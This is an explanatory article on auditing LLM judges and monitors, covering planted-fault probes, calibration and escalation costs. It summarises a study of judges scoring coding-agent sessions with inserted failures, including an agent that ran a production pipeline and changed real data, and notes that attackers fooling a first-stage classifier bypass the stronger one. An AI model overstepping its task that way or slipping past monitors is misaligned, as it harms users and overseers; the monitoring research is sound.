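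The auditor should check whether the judge's stated reason for flagging an output matches the actual fault, whether that fault was planted or natural. GPT-4o flagged 75% of the flawed science solutions but correctly described the first error in 41%. Llama flagged 24% of the wrong medical answers and named the right problem in 5%. A Claude model decided whether each description matched the experts'. If a judge flags a faulty output for the wrong reason, the reviewer will look at the wrong sentence, and the judge might easily miss the same fault in a different reply.

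### Matched pairs and sound outputs

In an ordinary probe set, the faulty outputs may differ from the sound ones in other ways. For example, the shop's wrong replies may be longer because the assistant makes more mistakes on complicated questions. A judge that just gave lower scores to long replies would then appear to detect faults. A matched pair rules out this explanation because it consists of the same reply with and without the fault. Doddapaneni and colleagues paired altered answers with the originals in this way and checked whether a judge gave the altered version a lower score.

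Auditors can also keep the content fixed and change something that shouldn't matter. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik built 375 controlled pairs of answers to test what sways five judges. Most preferred formatted text to plain prose, in some cases strongly. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. But when the shorter answer was incomplete, the judges chose the complete one 88–100% of the time, so they weren't choosing by length alone.

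A live judge grades one reply at a time, so the shop should present the two replies in each pair separately. Half of the probes in a paired set are faulty, which inflates precision. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has a precision of 89% on such a set. At the shop, where 2% of replies are wrong, its precision would be 14%.

A probe set without enough sound outputs can make a useless judge look excellent. Doddapaneni and colleagues had 516 altered answers that deserved no penalty. Some were attempts at damage that the students had found harmless, and others were paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are the results for two of the judges they tested, with the range across four groups of faults:

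| Judge and prompt | Faults missed | Harmless changes penalised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple prompt | 25–57% | 29% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with a rubric | 33–85% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with the original answer as reference | 4–49% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B, with the original answer as reference | 1–5% | 87% |

In the first two rows, the judge missed a fault if its score stayed the same, and penalised a harmless change if its score changed at all. In the last two, it missed a fault if it gave full marks, and penalised a harmless change if it didn't. Llama caught by far the most faults, but the last column shows that it almost never gave full marks to anything. Adding a rubric to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt made it more lenient towards both harmless changes and faults. These models are now old, so the percentages don't describe current judges, but a newer judge can also be too strict or too lenient.

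The sound probes should include difficult cases. If the shop uses only short replies about opening hours, the judge will flag almost none of them. The shop should add correct replies that look wrong, such as one that gives a customer 60 days because the policy has an exception for Christmas presents.

Sound outputs can also expose a mistake in the audit itself. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*, a Japanese trade report, describes a test from a Google blog post of 16 October 2026. Google was testing a plugin that helps coding agents operate its cloud services, and it used a judge that read only each agent's final answer. Across 11 prompts, the judge failed three runs that had met the criteria. One criterion was that the agent should check a command's syntax before running it. An agent could do this without mentioning it in its answer, so the judge could not detect the check. The remedy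 was to give the judge the command log, and a test set of only faulty runs would not have revealed the need for it.

### Error seeding

Software engineers have used planted faults since the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known errors to a program, without telling the testers, to estimate how many unknown errors it contained. The method is called error seeding or fault seeding.

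Suppose the shop plants 50 faults in a batch of replies and the judge finds 40 of them. It also flags 24 replies that nobody tampered with and that a reviewer confirms are wrong. These are native faults, meaning ones that were there already. If the judge finds native faults as often as planted ones, it has found 80% of them, and the total is

24 ÷ (40/50) = 30

So about six native faults remain undiscovered. But suppose the planted faults were crude and the judge finds only 40% of the native ones. The total is then 24 ÷ 0.4 = 60, and 36 faults remain. The counts of 40 and 24 are the same in both cases, so the shop couldn't tell from the data which case it was in.

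Planting more faults would not help with this. With 50, sampling error leaves the judge's true detection rate on planted faults between about 67% and 89%, which would put the native total between 27 and 36. Planting 5,000 would narrow the estimate of the native total almost to a single number, but that number would still be near 30 even if the real total was 60. Cameron (2013) explains in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* that the share of seeded faults found represents the overall effectiveness of testing only if seeded faults represent actual ones.

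*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this assumption on conventional software. The experiment used 17 Pascal programs, written by different programmers to do the same job, to produce 408 versions with one seeded error each. The measure of difficulty was how long a program ran, on average, before it failed. The seeded errors varied widely in how hard they were to find, and so did the native ones. This gives the method some support, because it shows that seeded errors needn't all be easy. But the calculation above depends on average difficulty, which could still be very different for the two groups.

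Later versions of the method sorted errors by difficulty and seeded each category separately. The shop could do the same by planting wrong dates, invented exceptions and omitted conditions in separate groups. This still wouldn't cover types of fault it hasn't thought of.

The shop can also check the assumption directly. Staff look for faults in a random sample of live replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the shop then counts how many of those faults the judge had flagged. Even a few natural faults can reveal a large gap. If the judge caught 9 of 20, its sensitivity to faults that staff can recognise is probably between 26% and 66%, clearly below the 80% it reached on planted ones.

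### How many probes

Suppose the judge correctly passes 90 of 100 sound probes. Its estimated specificity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 94%. (This uses Wilson's method, which works better than the usual textbook formula when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.) The shop should expect between about 60 and 170 false alarms for every 1,000 sound live replies, so it might need one reviewer or three. If the judge passes 900 of 1,000 sound probes instead, the interval narrows to between 88% and 92%.

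Even if the judge catches all 60 faulty probes, the shop can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 5%. A judge that misses 5% of faults would still have about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 in a row. In general, zero misses in n faulty probes is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3/n. To show that the judge misses fewer than 1% of faults, the shop would need about 300 faulty probes and no misses.

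These numbers apply separately to each type of fault the shop cares about. If the 60 probes consist of ten wrong dates, ten wrong prices and so on, a judge that catches all ten wrong dates could still miss as many as 26% of wrong dates in general.

The calculations also assume that the probes are independent. Twenty altered versions of one reply provide much less information than altered versions of twenty different replies, because a judge that misunderstands the one original may get all twenty wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, o3-mini flagged 48.5% of 196 flawed sentences in legal arguments. If the sentences had been independent, the interval would have been about 7 points either way. But they all came from arguments that addressed the same ten questions, and the paper's interval, which allows for this, is about 20 points either way, roughly what 25 independent sentences would give.

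To compare two judges, the shop should run both on the same probes and look at the items on which they differ. Suppose one judge catches 85 of 100 faults, the other catches 78, and 75 of those faults are caught by both. The first judge alone then caught ten, and the second alone caught three. If the judges were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so the seven-point lead is only weak evidence.

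The shop should also hold back some probes. If it tries twenty versions of a prompt and picks the one with the best score, part of that score will be luck. Testing the chosen version on the held-back probes gives a fairer score.

### Apollo Research's test of 16 judges

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026) is a large test on planted faults, and most of its judges were current models at the time. Apollo, which studies and sells monitoring tools for AI agents, wanted to know which models best judge how much harm a coding agent has done when they read the complete record of a session afterwards and don't have to block anything in real time.

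The sessions came from Apollo Research's own collection and from SWE-chat, a public dataset of real coding sessions. A language model edited each one to insert a failure at a chosen level of severity, with instructions to keep the result realistic. A filter then removed sessions that didn't read as plausible. For example, the editing model sometimes added the output of a tool that the agent had never called. This left 2,904 sessions, each with one of five kinds of failure:

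- exposing passwords or other credentials
- ignoring the user's instructions
- exposing personal data
- deleting things without authorisation
- other safety and security problems, such as code with an exploitable weakness

Each of the 16 judges read the whole session with a rubric for the relevant kind of failure, and gave a severity score from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). The judges were not told what the editing model had inserted, where, or how severe it was meant to be. But having the right rubric made the task easier than a live audit, where nobody can tell the judge which rubric applies.

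The editing model didn't always produce a failure of the intended severity, so the intended severity was too imprecise to use as the correct score. Apollo Research built a pipeline in which several models scored, reviewed and corrected each case, knowing exactly what failure had been inserted. The researchers adjusted the pipeline until its scores matched their own intuitions in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand.

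Apollo Research compared judges with these reference scores in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely a judge's ranking of the sessions matches the reference ranking, and equals 1 if the two are identical. The mean absolute error is the average number of points between the judge's score and the reference score. Apollo Research calls closeness to the reference "calibration", a different meaning from the two the word has in other papers. The study reports no sensitivity or specificity, and leaves yes-or-no detection to later work.

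With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.8 ordered the sessions best, with a ρ of 0.90. Claude Sonnet 5 came close at 40% of the cost. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse at ordering but had the smallest average error of any single judge, 0.90 points. Gemini 3 Flash was the best of the cheap judges. Apollo Research recommends these configurations, with prices per graded session:

| Judge or combination | Reasoning | Price |
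|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | high | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash + GPT-5.4 Nano | high for both | $0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash + GPT-5.4 + Claude Sonnet 5 | high for Gemini, off for the others | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | high | $0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro + GPT-5.5 + Claude Opus 4.8 | high for all | $0.89 |

At these prices, grading all 2,904 sessions would cost about $116 with Gemini 3 Flash and $1,220 with Opus 4.8. But several other inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did poorly enough that Apollo Research advises against using them alone. Haiku mostly failed to report violations, and Flash-Lite tended to score how well the agent had done its task instead of whether it had committed violations.

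Reasoning before answering helped the small judges most. Without it, Haiku 4.5 had a ρ of 0.69, Flash-Lite 0.67 and GPT-5.4 Mini 0.72. Reasoning raised the small models' ρ by 0.06 to 0.09, but these three were still well behind Opus 4.8. The frontier models gained almost nothing (0.012 for Opus 4.8). Apollo Research suggests this may be because the prompt already required a detailed, structured justification, so the stronger models did their reasoning there.

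Judges also used the scale differently. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran the full production pipeline and changed real data. The reference score was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2 because no lasting damage seemed to follow, Opus 4.8 gave it a 5, and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. In another session, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, Opus 4.8 gave it a 3, and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. An auditor who flagged every score of 7 or higher would flag both sessions with GPT-5.5 as the judge and neither with Opus 4.8. Lowering the threshold to 4 or 5 would let Opus 4.8 flag only the serious session, but no threshold would separate the two for GPT-5.5 because it gave them the same score.

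#### Averaging different models

Averaging the scores of different models worked better than running one model several times. Repeated runs average out a judge's random variation, but if the judge always scores production incidents too leniently, the average of ten runs will also be too lenient. Two different judges may err in opposite directions. Even with small judges, spending the money for a second call on a different model was better than repeating the same one in almost all cases, and two cheap models often beat one expensive one. The recommended cheap pair includes GPT-5.4 Nano, although Apollo Research rarely found that model useful alone.

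The benefit depends on how different the models are. Apollo Research subtracted each judge's score from the reference and measured how strongly these errors correlated between judges. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Mistakes in the reference scores wouldn't easily explain why the errors correlated within two families and not the third, since such mistakes could make all the judges appear to err together.

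A short calculation shows what such a correlation costs. If k judges have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Averaging the scores of two judges halves the error variance if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.78, adding the second judge reduces the variance by only 11%, and adding more judges with the same correlation can't reduce it by more than 22% in total. In Apollo Research's data, the best-scoring combinations of two or three models all included models from different families.

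However, combining the strongest judges brought small gains. Adding GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 raised ρ from 0.90 to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92, for about twice the price of Opus 4.8 alone. The trio with the lowest average error had an error of 0.82 points, compared with 0.90 for GPT-5.5. Apollo Research chose these combinations and scored them on the same sessions, so it describes the improvement as an upper bound.

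#### The circularity problem

Apollo Research's most important warning is that language models produced the reference scores, so a judge does well by agreeing with other language models, whether or not they are right. If the pipeline relied heavily on one model family, judges from that family would probably gain an advantage. The same problem may inflate the combinations' scores, since an average of several models resembles a pipeline made of several models. The 100 cases checked by hand offer some protection, but the researchers adjusted the pipeline until it matched their intuitions, so the 99% agreement isn't an independent test of it.

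The comparison between judges is therefore more useful than the absolute scores. Based on this study, an auditor could reasonably start with Gemini 3 Flash, but should still test it on the faults they care about. A single judge's ρ varied by up to about 0.15 between the five kinds of failure. Unauthorised deletions were the easiest for nearly every judge, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most. Evidence about the worst incidents is especially limited, because only 45 sessions had a severity of 10.

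### Google's guidance on auditing judges

Google's published general advice for teams that want to check a judge is to measure whether it gives the same output the same score each time, compare its verdicts with those of human experts, and use more than one judge, as Lagonsin (2026, October) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*.

The first check takes little effort because it needs no known answers. Large swings between runs suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. But a judge that never flags anything is also stable, so stability can't replace probes. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that a judge can give the same verdict across runs for different reasons. For instructions that call for subjective judgement, the rationale stayed the same in only 35–83% of cases, depending on how detailed the evidence was. For instructions to extract specific items, the figure was above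 90%. The paper recommends using ordinary code for anything that code can verify, and keeping the judge for questions of meaning.

Google recommends comparing the judge with experts using measures that correct for chance, rather than raw agreement. Cohen's kappa is one such measure. A team that has probes can also report sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on the base rate as kappa does.

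When several judges are used, Google advises giving each one a single criterion, such as factual accuracy or tone, so that good formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy. It also recommends running at least two models on the same output and watching for disagreement. Apollo Research's results suggest choosing the models from different families. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that repeated samples add little when their errors are correlated, and recommends reporting how far judges' errors depend on each other. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

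Two judges may agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. The shop can tell these cases apart on probes, where it knows the right answers. If both judges miss the same 15 of 100 planted faults, their agreement on live replies should not reassure the shop that those replies are free of that kind of fault.

The shop will also have to repeat the test. According to ITmedia, Google advises keeping a golden set in which experts have defined the expected behaviour, and using it continually, because an update to the model, its tools or the software around them can change how a system behaves. Likewise, if the provider replaces the model behind the judge's name, the shop's existing figures for sensitivity and specificity will describe the old judge.

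## Turning scores into probabilities and choosing what to flag

If a judge gives scores, the shop has to decide how suspicious a reply must look before an employee reads it. This is hard because the judge generates "90% sure" the same way it generates any other text, so nothing ensures that nine in ten replies with that score are wrong.

Scores out of ten have the same problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judge models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on responses to 5,000 prompts, with each model rating each response ten times. The most consistent models gave a response its most common score in 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40–50%. The scores also bunched near the top. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even the worse response in each pair an average score between 7 and 8, so an 8 from either model is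 weak evidence that a response is good.

Stated confidence can bunch even more tightly. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters checked the steps taken by AI agents, and 89% of its confidence values were exactly 0.90, so no threshold can separate those cases from each other.

A score may also measure something other than likelihood, as the severity scores in Apollo Research's study do. Some judges in that study also made errors that varied from case to case. A judge could score mild cases too high and serious ones too low, so subtracting a point from every score wouldn't correct it.

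### Comparing scores with observed fault rates

The shop can find out what a score means by checking it against probes. Suppose the judge states a chance of a fault for each of 500 probes, 50 of which are faulty, and uses only three values:

| Judge's score | Probes | Faulty | Observed fault rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 7 | 7% | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.50 |

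The order is right, since higher scores go with more faults, but all three numbers are far too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = (300 × 0.09 + 100 × 0.43 + 100 × 0.50) / 500 = 0.24

The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)² over individual replies, where the outcome is 1 for a faulty reply and 0 for a sound one. For example, a faulty reply with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, while a sound reply with the same score adds 0.81. The sum over the table's 500 replies is 79.4, so the Brier score is 79.4 / 500 = 0.159. Lower is better for both measures.

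If the shop replaces the three scores with the observed rates of 1%, 7% and 40%, the ECE on these probes falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.067. But a useless judge that gave every reply the base rate of 0.10 would also have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.09, which is worse than the corrected judge's but better than the original 0.159. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the auditor draws the groups.

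Looking up the observed rate works when the judge uses three values. If it uses fifty, some groups will contain only a handful of probes, and their fault rates will jump around by chance. Auditors therefore fit a smooth or stepped curve through all the probes. Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, uses the curve

q = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

where s is the judge's score, q is the corrected probability, logit(s) is the logarithm of the odds s / (1 − s), and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The shop chooses a and b to fit the probes. For the table above, a = 0.95 and b = −2.5 turn the scores into about 1%, 8% and 40%.

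Temperature scaling is a simpler version that sets b to zero and writes a as 1/T. With T = 2, it takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). It can reduce a judge's overconfidence in both directions, but it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it couldn't correct the middle row of the table.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the fault rate never falls as the score rises. If 12% of probes scored 0.6 are faulty but only 8% of an equally large group scored 0.7 are, it merges the two groups and gives both 10%. It can fit almost any pattern of errors, but it can also fit chance patterns, so it needs more probes.

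None of these corrections makes the judge better at telling faulty replies from sound ones. A curve that always rises keeps the replies in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. The shop should test the corrected scores on its held-back probes.

The corrected probabilities still describe the probe set, where 10% of replies are faulty. Only 2% of live replies are faulty, so the same score should mean a lower probability for them. The usual conversion multiplies the odds by the ratio of the live base-rate odds to the probe base-rate odds, (1/49) / (1/9), or about 0.18. This lowers the top group's probability from 40% to 11%, the middle group's from 7% to 1.4%, and the bottom group's from 1% to 0.2%. The conversion assumes that faulty replies have the same spread of scores in both sets, and that sound replies do too.

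### Where the score comes from

The auditor can prompt the judge to state its confidence, which takes almost no extra compute and works with any model. Alternatively, the auditor can read the probability the judge assigns to a verdict such as "yes" before the judge generates any text. This requires a provider that reveals these probabilities, and it works poorly with judges that write out their reasoning first, because the verdict then depends on the reasoning. The auditor has to convert answers such as "sound, 90% sure" into a fault probability, in this case 10%, before grouping them.

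Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, compared both kinds of score on pairs of chatbot answers, where the judge had to predict which answer most people preferred. Their own method, "simulated annotators", prompts the judge five times. Each prompt contains five example choices by a different human annotator, and the method averages the resulting probabilities. These are the ECEs:

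| Judge | Token probability | Stated confidence | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.095 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.058 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.374 | 0.414 | 0.075 |

GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence also barely separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55. Most of the improvement from simulated annotators seems to come from varying the prompt, because GPT-4-turbo's ECE was still 0.113 when Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices with random ones. These judges are several generations old, but Girrbach and colleagues found similar bunching in newer open models.

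Girrbach and colleagues computed finer scores by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's token probabilities. If a judge has a 60% chance of writing "8" and a 40% chance of writing "7", the score becomes 7.6. This broke many ties. Across ten sets of paired responses, it raised the share of pairs that Phi-4 ordered correctly from 74% to 80%, but lowered Qwen3 14B's share from 74% to 64%. Asking Qwen3 14B whether a response was good and using its probability of "yes" as the score raised its share to 78%, although most of those scores were close to 0 or 1. A finer score makes it easier to set a threshold, but it still needs probes before anyone can read it as a fault rate.

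An auditor who can't see the judge's token probabilities can run the judge ten times on the same output and use the fraction of runs that flag it as the score. Seven flags give a score of 0.7. This takes ten times as much compute as a single run, and an output that the judge wrongly flags every time still scores 1.0.

### Activation probes on the judge

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) read the score from the judge's internal activations instead. The judge compares two responses, writes out its reasoning and any doubts, and gives a verdict. An activation probe then estimates the chance that the verdict is right by computing a weighted sum of the activations at the last token, taken from a layer near the middle of the model. Radharapu and colleagues trained the weights on 4,000 labelled verdicts by minimising the Brier score, and left the judge unchanged.

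They compared the activation probe with stated confidence and with the share of ten samples that agreed with the majority. The table gives the ECE for two of their eight judges. "Familiar" items come from the same collection as the probe's training examples. The probe was not trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Judge | Test items | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
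| Llama 8B | familiar | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.075 |
| Qwen 32B | familiar | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Llama 8B | JudgeBench | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 8B | RewardBench | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The activation probe and stated confidence each need one run of the judge, so each uses about a tenth of the computing power of the ten-sample method.

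The activation probe did worse than both alternatives on RewardBench because its estimates were too low. The items there are easy, and Qwen 32B got 94% of them right, so a judge that always reports near certainty looks well calibrated. Radharapu and colleagues argue that low estimates are useful where a wrong verdict has serious consequences. For the shop, low estimates would mean sending too many easy cases for a second opinion.

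The activation probe's good calibration also made it hard to see how poorly it separated right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, its AUROC for Llama 8B's verdicts was 0.52, barely above chance. Llama 8B was right on 55% of those items, so an estimate near 55% for every verdict would be well calibrated. The probe's best AUROC was 0.71, for Qwen 32B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69.

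The comparison was also uneven. Radharapu and colleagues trained the activation probe on 4,000 labels but tuned the other methods only by changing the prompt, score range, temperature and number of samples. Logistic scaling of the stated confidence, fitted to the same labels, might have closed much of the gap. An auditor who can't see the judge's hidden states has to use such a correction. With a small open judge, the probe is a reasonable option, but the auditor may have to retrain it whenever the judge changes.

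### Using a correction on a different task

A correction fitted on questions about returns may fail on questions about shoe sizes. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this with 40 items from each of eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, code, summaries and questions about a passage. Eight open judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters scored a model's answers from 0 to 1 for correctness, given the question and a reference answer. They fitted each correction on 24 items from one task and applied it to 24 items from another, which gave 448 combinations of judge, fitting task and test task.

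The original scores had an average Brier score of 0.414. The corrections changed it as follows:

| Correction | Labels used for fitting | Average change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Logistic | one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
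| Temperature | 16 items from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Logistic | 16 items from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen labels from the task being audited were more useful than 24 from a different task. Logistic scaling probably transfers poorly between tasks because its second parameter, b, reflects the fault rate of the task it was fitted on. In about a fifth of the fits on another task, logistic scaling gave almost every answer the same probability.

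The best result in the table, a reduction of 0.171, leaves a Brier score of 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 from assigning every answer a probability of 0.5. The correction mostly removed overconfidence from judges that could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

Stronger judges needed less correction and could more easily be made worse by it. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started at 0.299, and logistic scaling fitted on another task made 55% of their cases worse. Afrin and Shihab later added Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232. Logistic scaling fitted on another task raised that to about 0.284, while using 16 labels from the new task lowered it to about 0.180 and made none of the 56 cases worse. Because they tested only one frontier judge, this result only suggests a trend.

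The difference in fault rates between two tasks is not a reliable predictor of a failed transfer. Its size had a correlation of 0.25 with the harm from logistic scaling, with an interval that included zero. When a second model wrote the answers, the correlation was 0.09. Tasks with the same fault rate can still differ in how scores relate to correctness. Suppose half the answers in each task get a score of 0.25 and half get 0.75. In the first task, these scores match the true rates of correct answers. In the second, the rates are reversed, so answers scored 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and answers scored 0.75 are correct 25% of the time. Half the answers are correct in both tasks, but every score in the second is off by 0.5.

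Adjusting for a new base rate without new labels didn't help either. An automatic method that estimated the base rate from the scores alone made 49% of cases worse. The conversion above, from 10% to 2% faults, is safer than this method only if the shop's probes resemble its live replies.

These results may not carry over to frontier models. The answers came from two generators with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, which make frequent mistakes that are probably more obvious than a frontier model's. Sixteen of their answers include plenty of faults, but sixteen random replies from the shop's assistant would include none about 72% of the time. The shop would therefore need to choose probes that include faulty replies.

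### Choosing the threshold from costs

Once the scores behave like probabilities, costs determine where to put the threshold. Suppose an employee's review costs $2 and a missed fault costs $40. Reviewing a reply with fault probability p prevents an expected loss of p × $40, so it is worthwhile when

p × 40 > 2, or p > 0.05

The shop should review every reply with a fault probability above 5%. For the three groups from the probe table, adjusted to 10,000 live replies with 200 faults, the choices are:

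| Scores reviewed | Replies reviewed | Faults missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 200 | $8,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,467 | 40 | $4,530 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 3,520 | 12 | $7,520 |
| all | 10,000 | 0 | $20,000 |

Only the top group, with a fault probability of 11%, is above the 5% threshold, and reviewing that group alone costs the least. If the shop had applied the threshold to the judge's original scores, it would have reviewed everything, because even the lowest score was 0.1. If it had corrected the scores but ignored the change in base rate, it would have also reviewed the middle group and spent about $3,000 more.

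The rule assumes that reviewers catch every fault they read, early enough to prevent the loss. If they catch only a share r of those faults, the threshold rises to 2 / (40 × r). Individual clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* caught 44% of the wrong medical answers. At that rate, the threshold would be 11.4%, and none of the shop's three groups would be worth reviewing.

Faults also differ in cost, so a single figure of $40 won't suit all of them. If a wrong promise about a refund costs $400 and a wrong opening time costs $4, the thresholds are 0.5% and 50%. A shop that can pay for only 500 reviews doesn't need a threshold and can read the 500 replies with the highest scores. If a missed fault costs about the same in each case, those scores only need to be in the right order.

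*ScopeJudge* (2026) shows the trade-off between sensitivity and precision on real judges. Each judge decided whether a command proposed by an AI agent doing security testing stayed within the agreed targets. Experts had labelled 4,897 such decisions, and 7.7% were violations. The setting recommended for high-stakes work had 7 percentage points more sensitivity than the one recommended for saving money, or about 26 more violations caught on this set, but 11 points less precision. The two settings used different judges, so moving the threshold on a single judge might not produce the same trade-off.

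### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A person doesn't have to read every suspicious reply. In escalation, the small judge reads everything and passes selected cases to a stronger judge. With a price of $0.04 for Gemini 3 Flash and $0.42 for Claude Opus 4.8, as in Apollo Research's study, and 15% of 10,000 outputs passed on, the cost is

10,000 × $0.04 + 1,500 × $0.42 = $1,030

Using Opus 4.8 alone would cost $4,200. These prices are for reading whole coding sessions, so the shop's short replies would cost less, but the ratio between the two judges' prices matters more than the amounts. Escalation is cheaper here until the small judge escalates about 90% of the outputs.

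Jung and colleagues showed how to choose the confidence threshold so that the final verdicts have a guarantee. Their method accepts a judge's verdict if the judge is confident enough, and otherwise tries a stronger judge. If the last judge isn't confident enough either, the case gets no automatic verdict.

To set the threshold for one judge, the method starts near 1 and lowers it step by step on a labelled set of items. Each step counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people, then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement. At a high threshold, the judge disagrees with people on 3 of 100 accepted items. The upper limit, at 90% confidence, is about 7%, so the threshold can go lower. At the next step, the judge disagrees on 16 of 200. The observed rate is 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the method keeps the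 previous threshold.

Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries with 500 labelled items, a target of 90% agreement, and a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The accepted verdicts met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When the researchers used only GPT-4-turbo and set its threshold by the observed rate, without the upper limit, the verdicts met the target in 47.5% of splits.

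The chain gave a verdict on only 56% of the pairs. The two cheap judges settled a little over half of those, so about 69% of all pairs still went to GPT-4-turbo. With an easier target of 80% on a set of chatbot conversations, the chain gave a verdict on 79% of the pairs, and only about 30% went to GPT-4-turbo.

The guarantee covers how often the judge agrees with people on accepted cases, and it holds only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. It does not directly limit how many faulty replies the judge misses. At the shop, where 98% of replies are sound, a judge that confidently passes everything would satisfy a 95% guarantee. The shop would need a separate limit on the share of faulty probes that the judge confidently passes.

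In 2025, Anthropic tested a first stage that needs even less compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons by reusing the computations of the model that was about to answer, instead of running a separate small model. One version retrained a copy of that model's final layer as a classifier. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses a quarter of the full model's compute, but needed only about 4% by an illustrative estimate.

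Another version used an activation probe that scores every token. The method keeps a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token, then takes the highest value that average reaches, because an ordinary average would hide a short dangerous passage in a long prompt. If three tokens in a row score 1 and the rest of a 1,000-token prompt scores 0, this method gives 0.875, while the ordinary average is 0.003. The probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2% of the compute used to run the full model.

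Using either version as the first stage and a full-size classifier as the second cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The pair sometimes did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone, probably because the first stage removed some harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. But these classifiers read only the prompt, and the shop couldn't use them because they need access to the protected model's internals. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the first stage and tried to get past it.

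### Faults that escalation can't rescue

An attacker who fools the first stage doesn't have to fool the second, because the prompt never reaches the stronger model. Faults that the small judge misses through ordinary mistakes don't reach it either. If the shop escalates only the replies with a score of 0.9, that is about 15% of live replies, as in the cost calculation. But 40 of the 200 faults are among the replies that aren't escalated, so the sensitivity of the whole system couldn't exceed 80% even if the stronger judge never made a mistake. If the stronger judge caught 90% of the faults it read, the system's sensitivity would be 72%.

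Escalating the middle group as well would allow the stronger judge to catch up to 28 more faults. At Apollo Research's prices, this would add about $860, or $31 per fault, excluding the cost of reviewing the flags. That could be worthwhile if a missed fault costs $40 and the stronger judge catches nearly all of those 28 faults.

However, the stronger judge isn't always better. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) had two judges solve the tasks whose answers they were supposed to check. On a task about time intervals, the frontier judge succeeded in one of three attempts and the smaller judge in all three. The frontier judge's solutions contained a version of the bug it had praised in other answers. Escalating that task would have replaced a good verdict with a bad one. Three attempts are very few, but the check took only twelve calls per judge and cost 15 pence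 for the frontier model, so an auditor can easily repeat it before deciding which cases to escalate.

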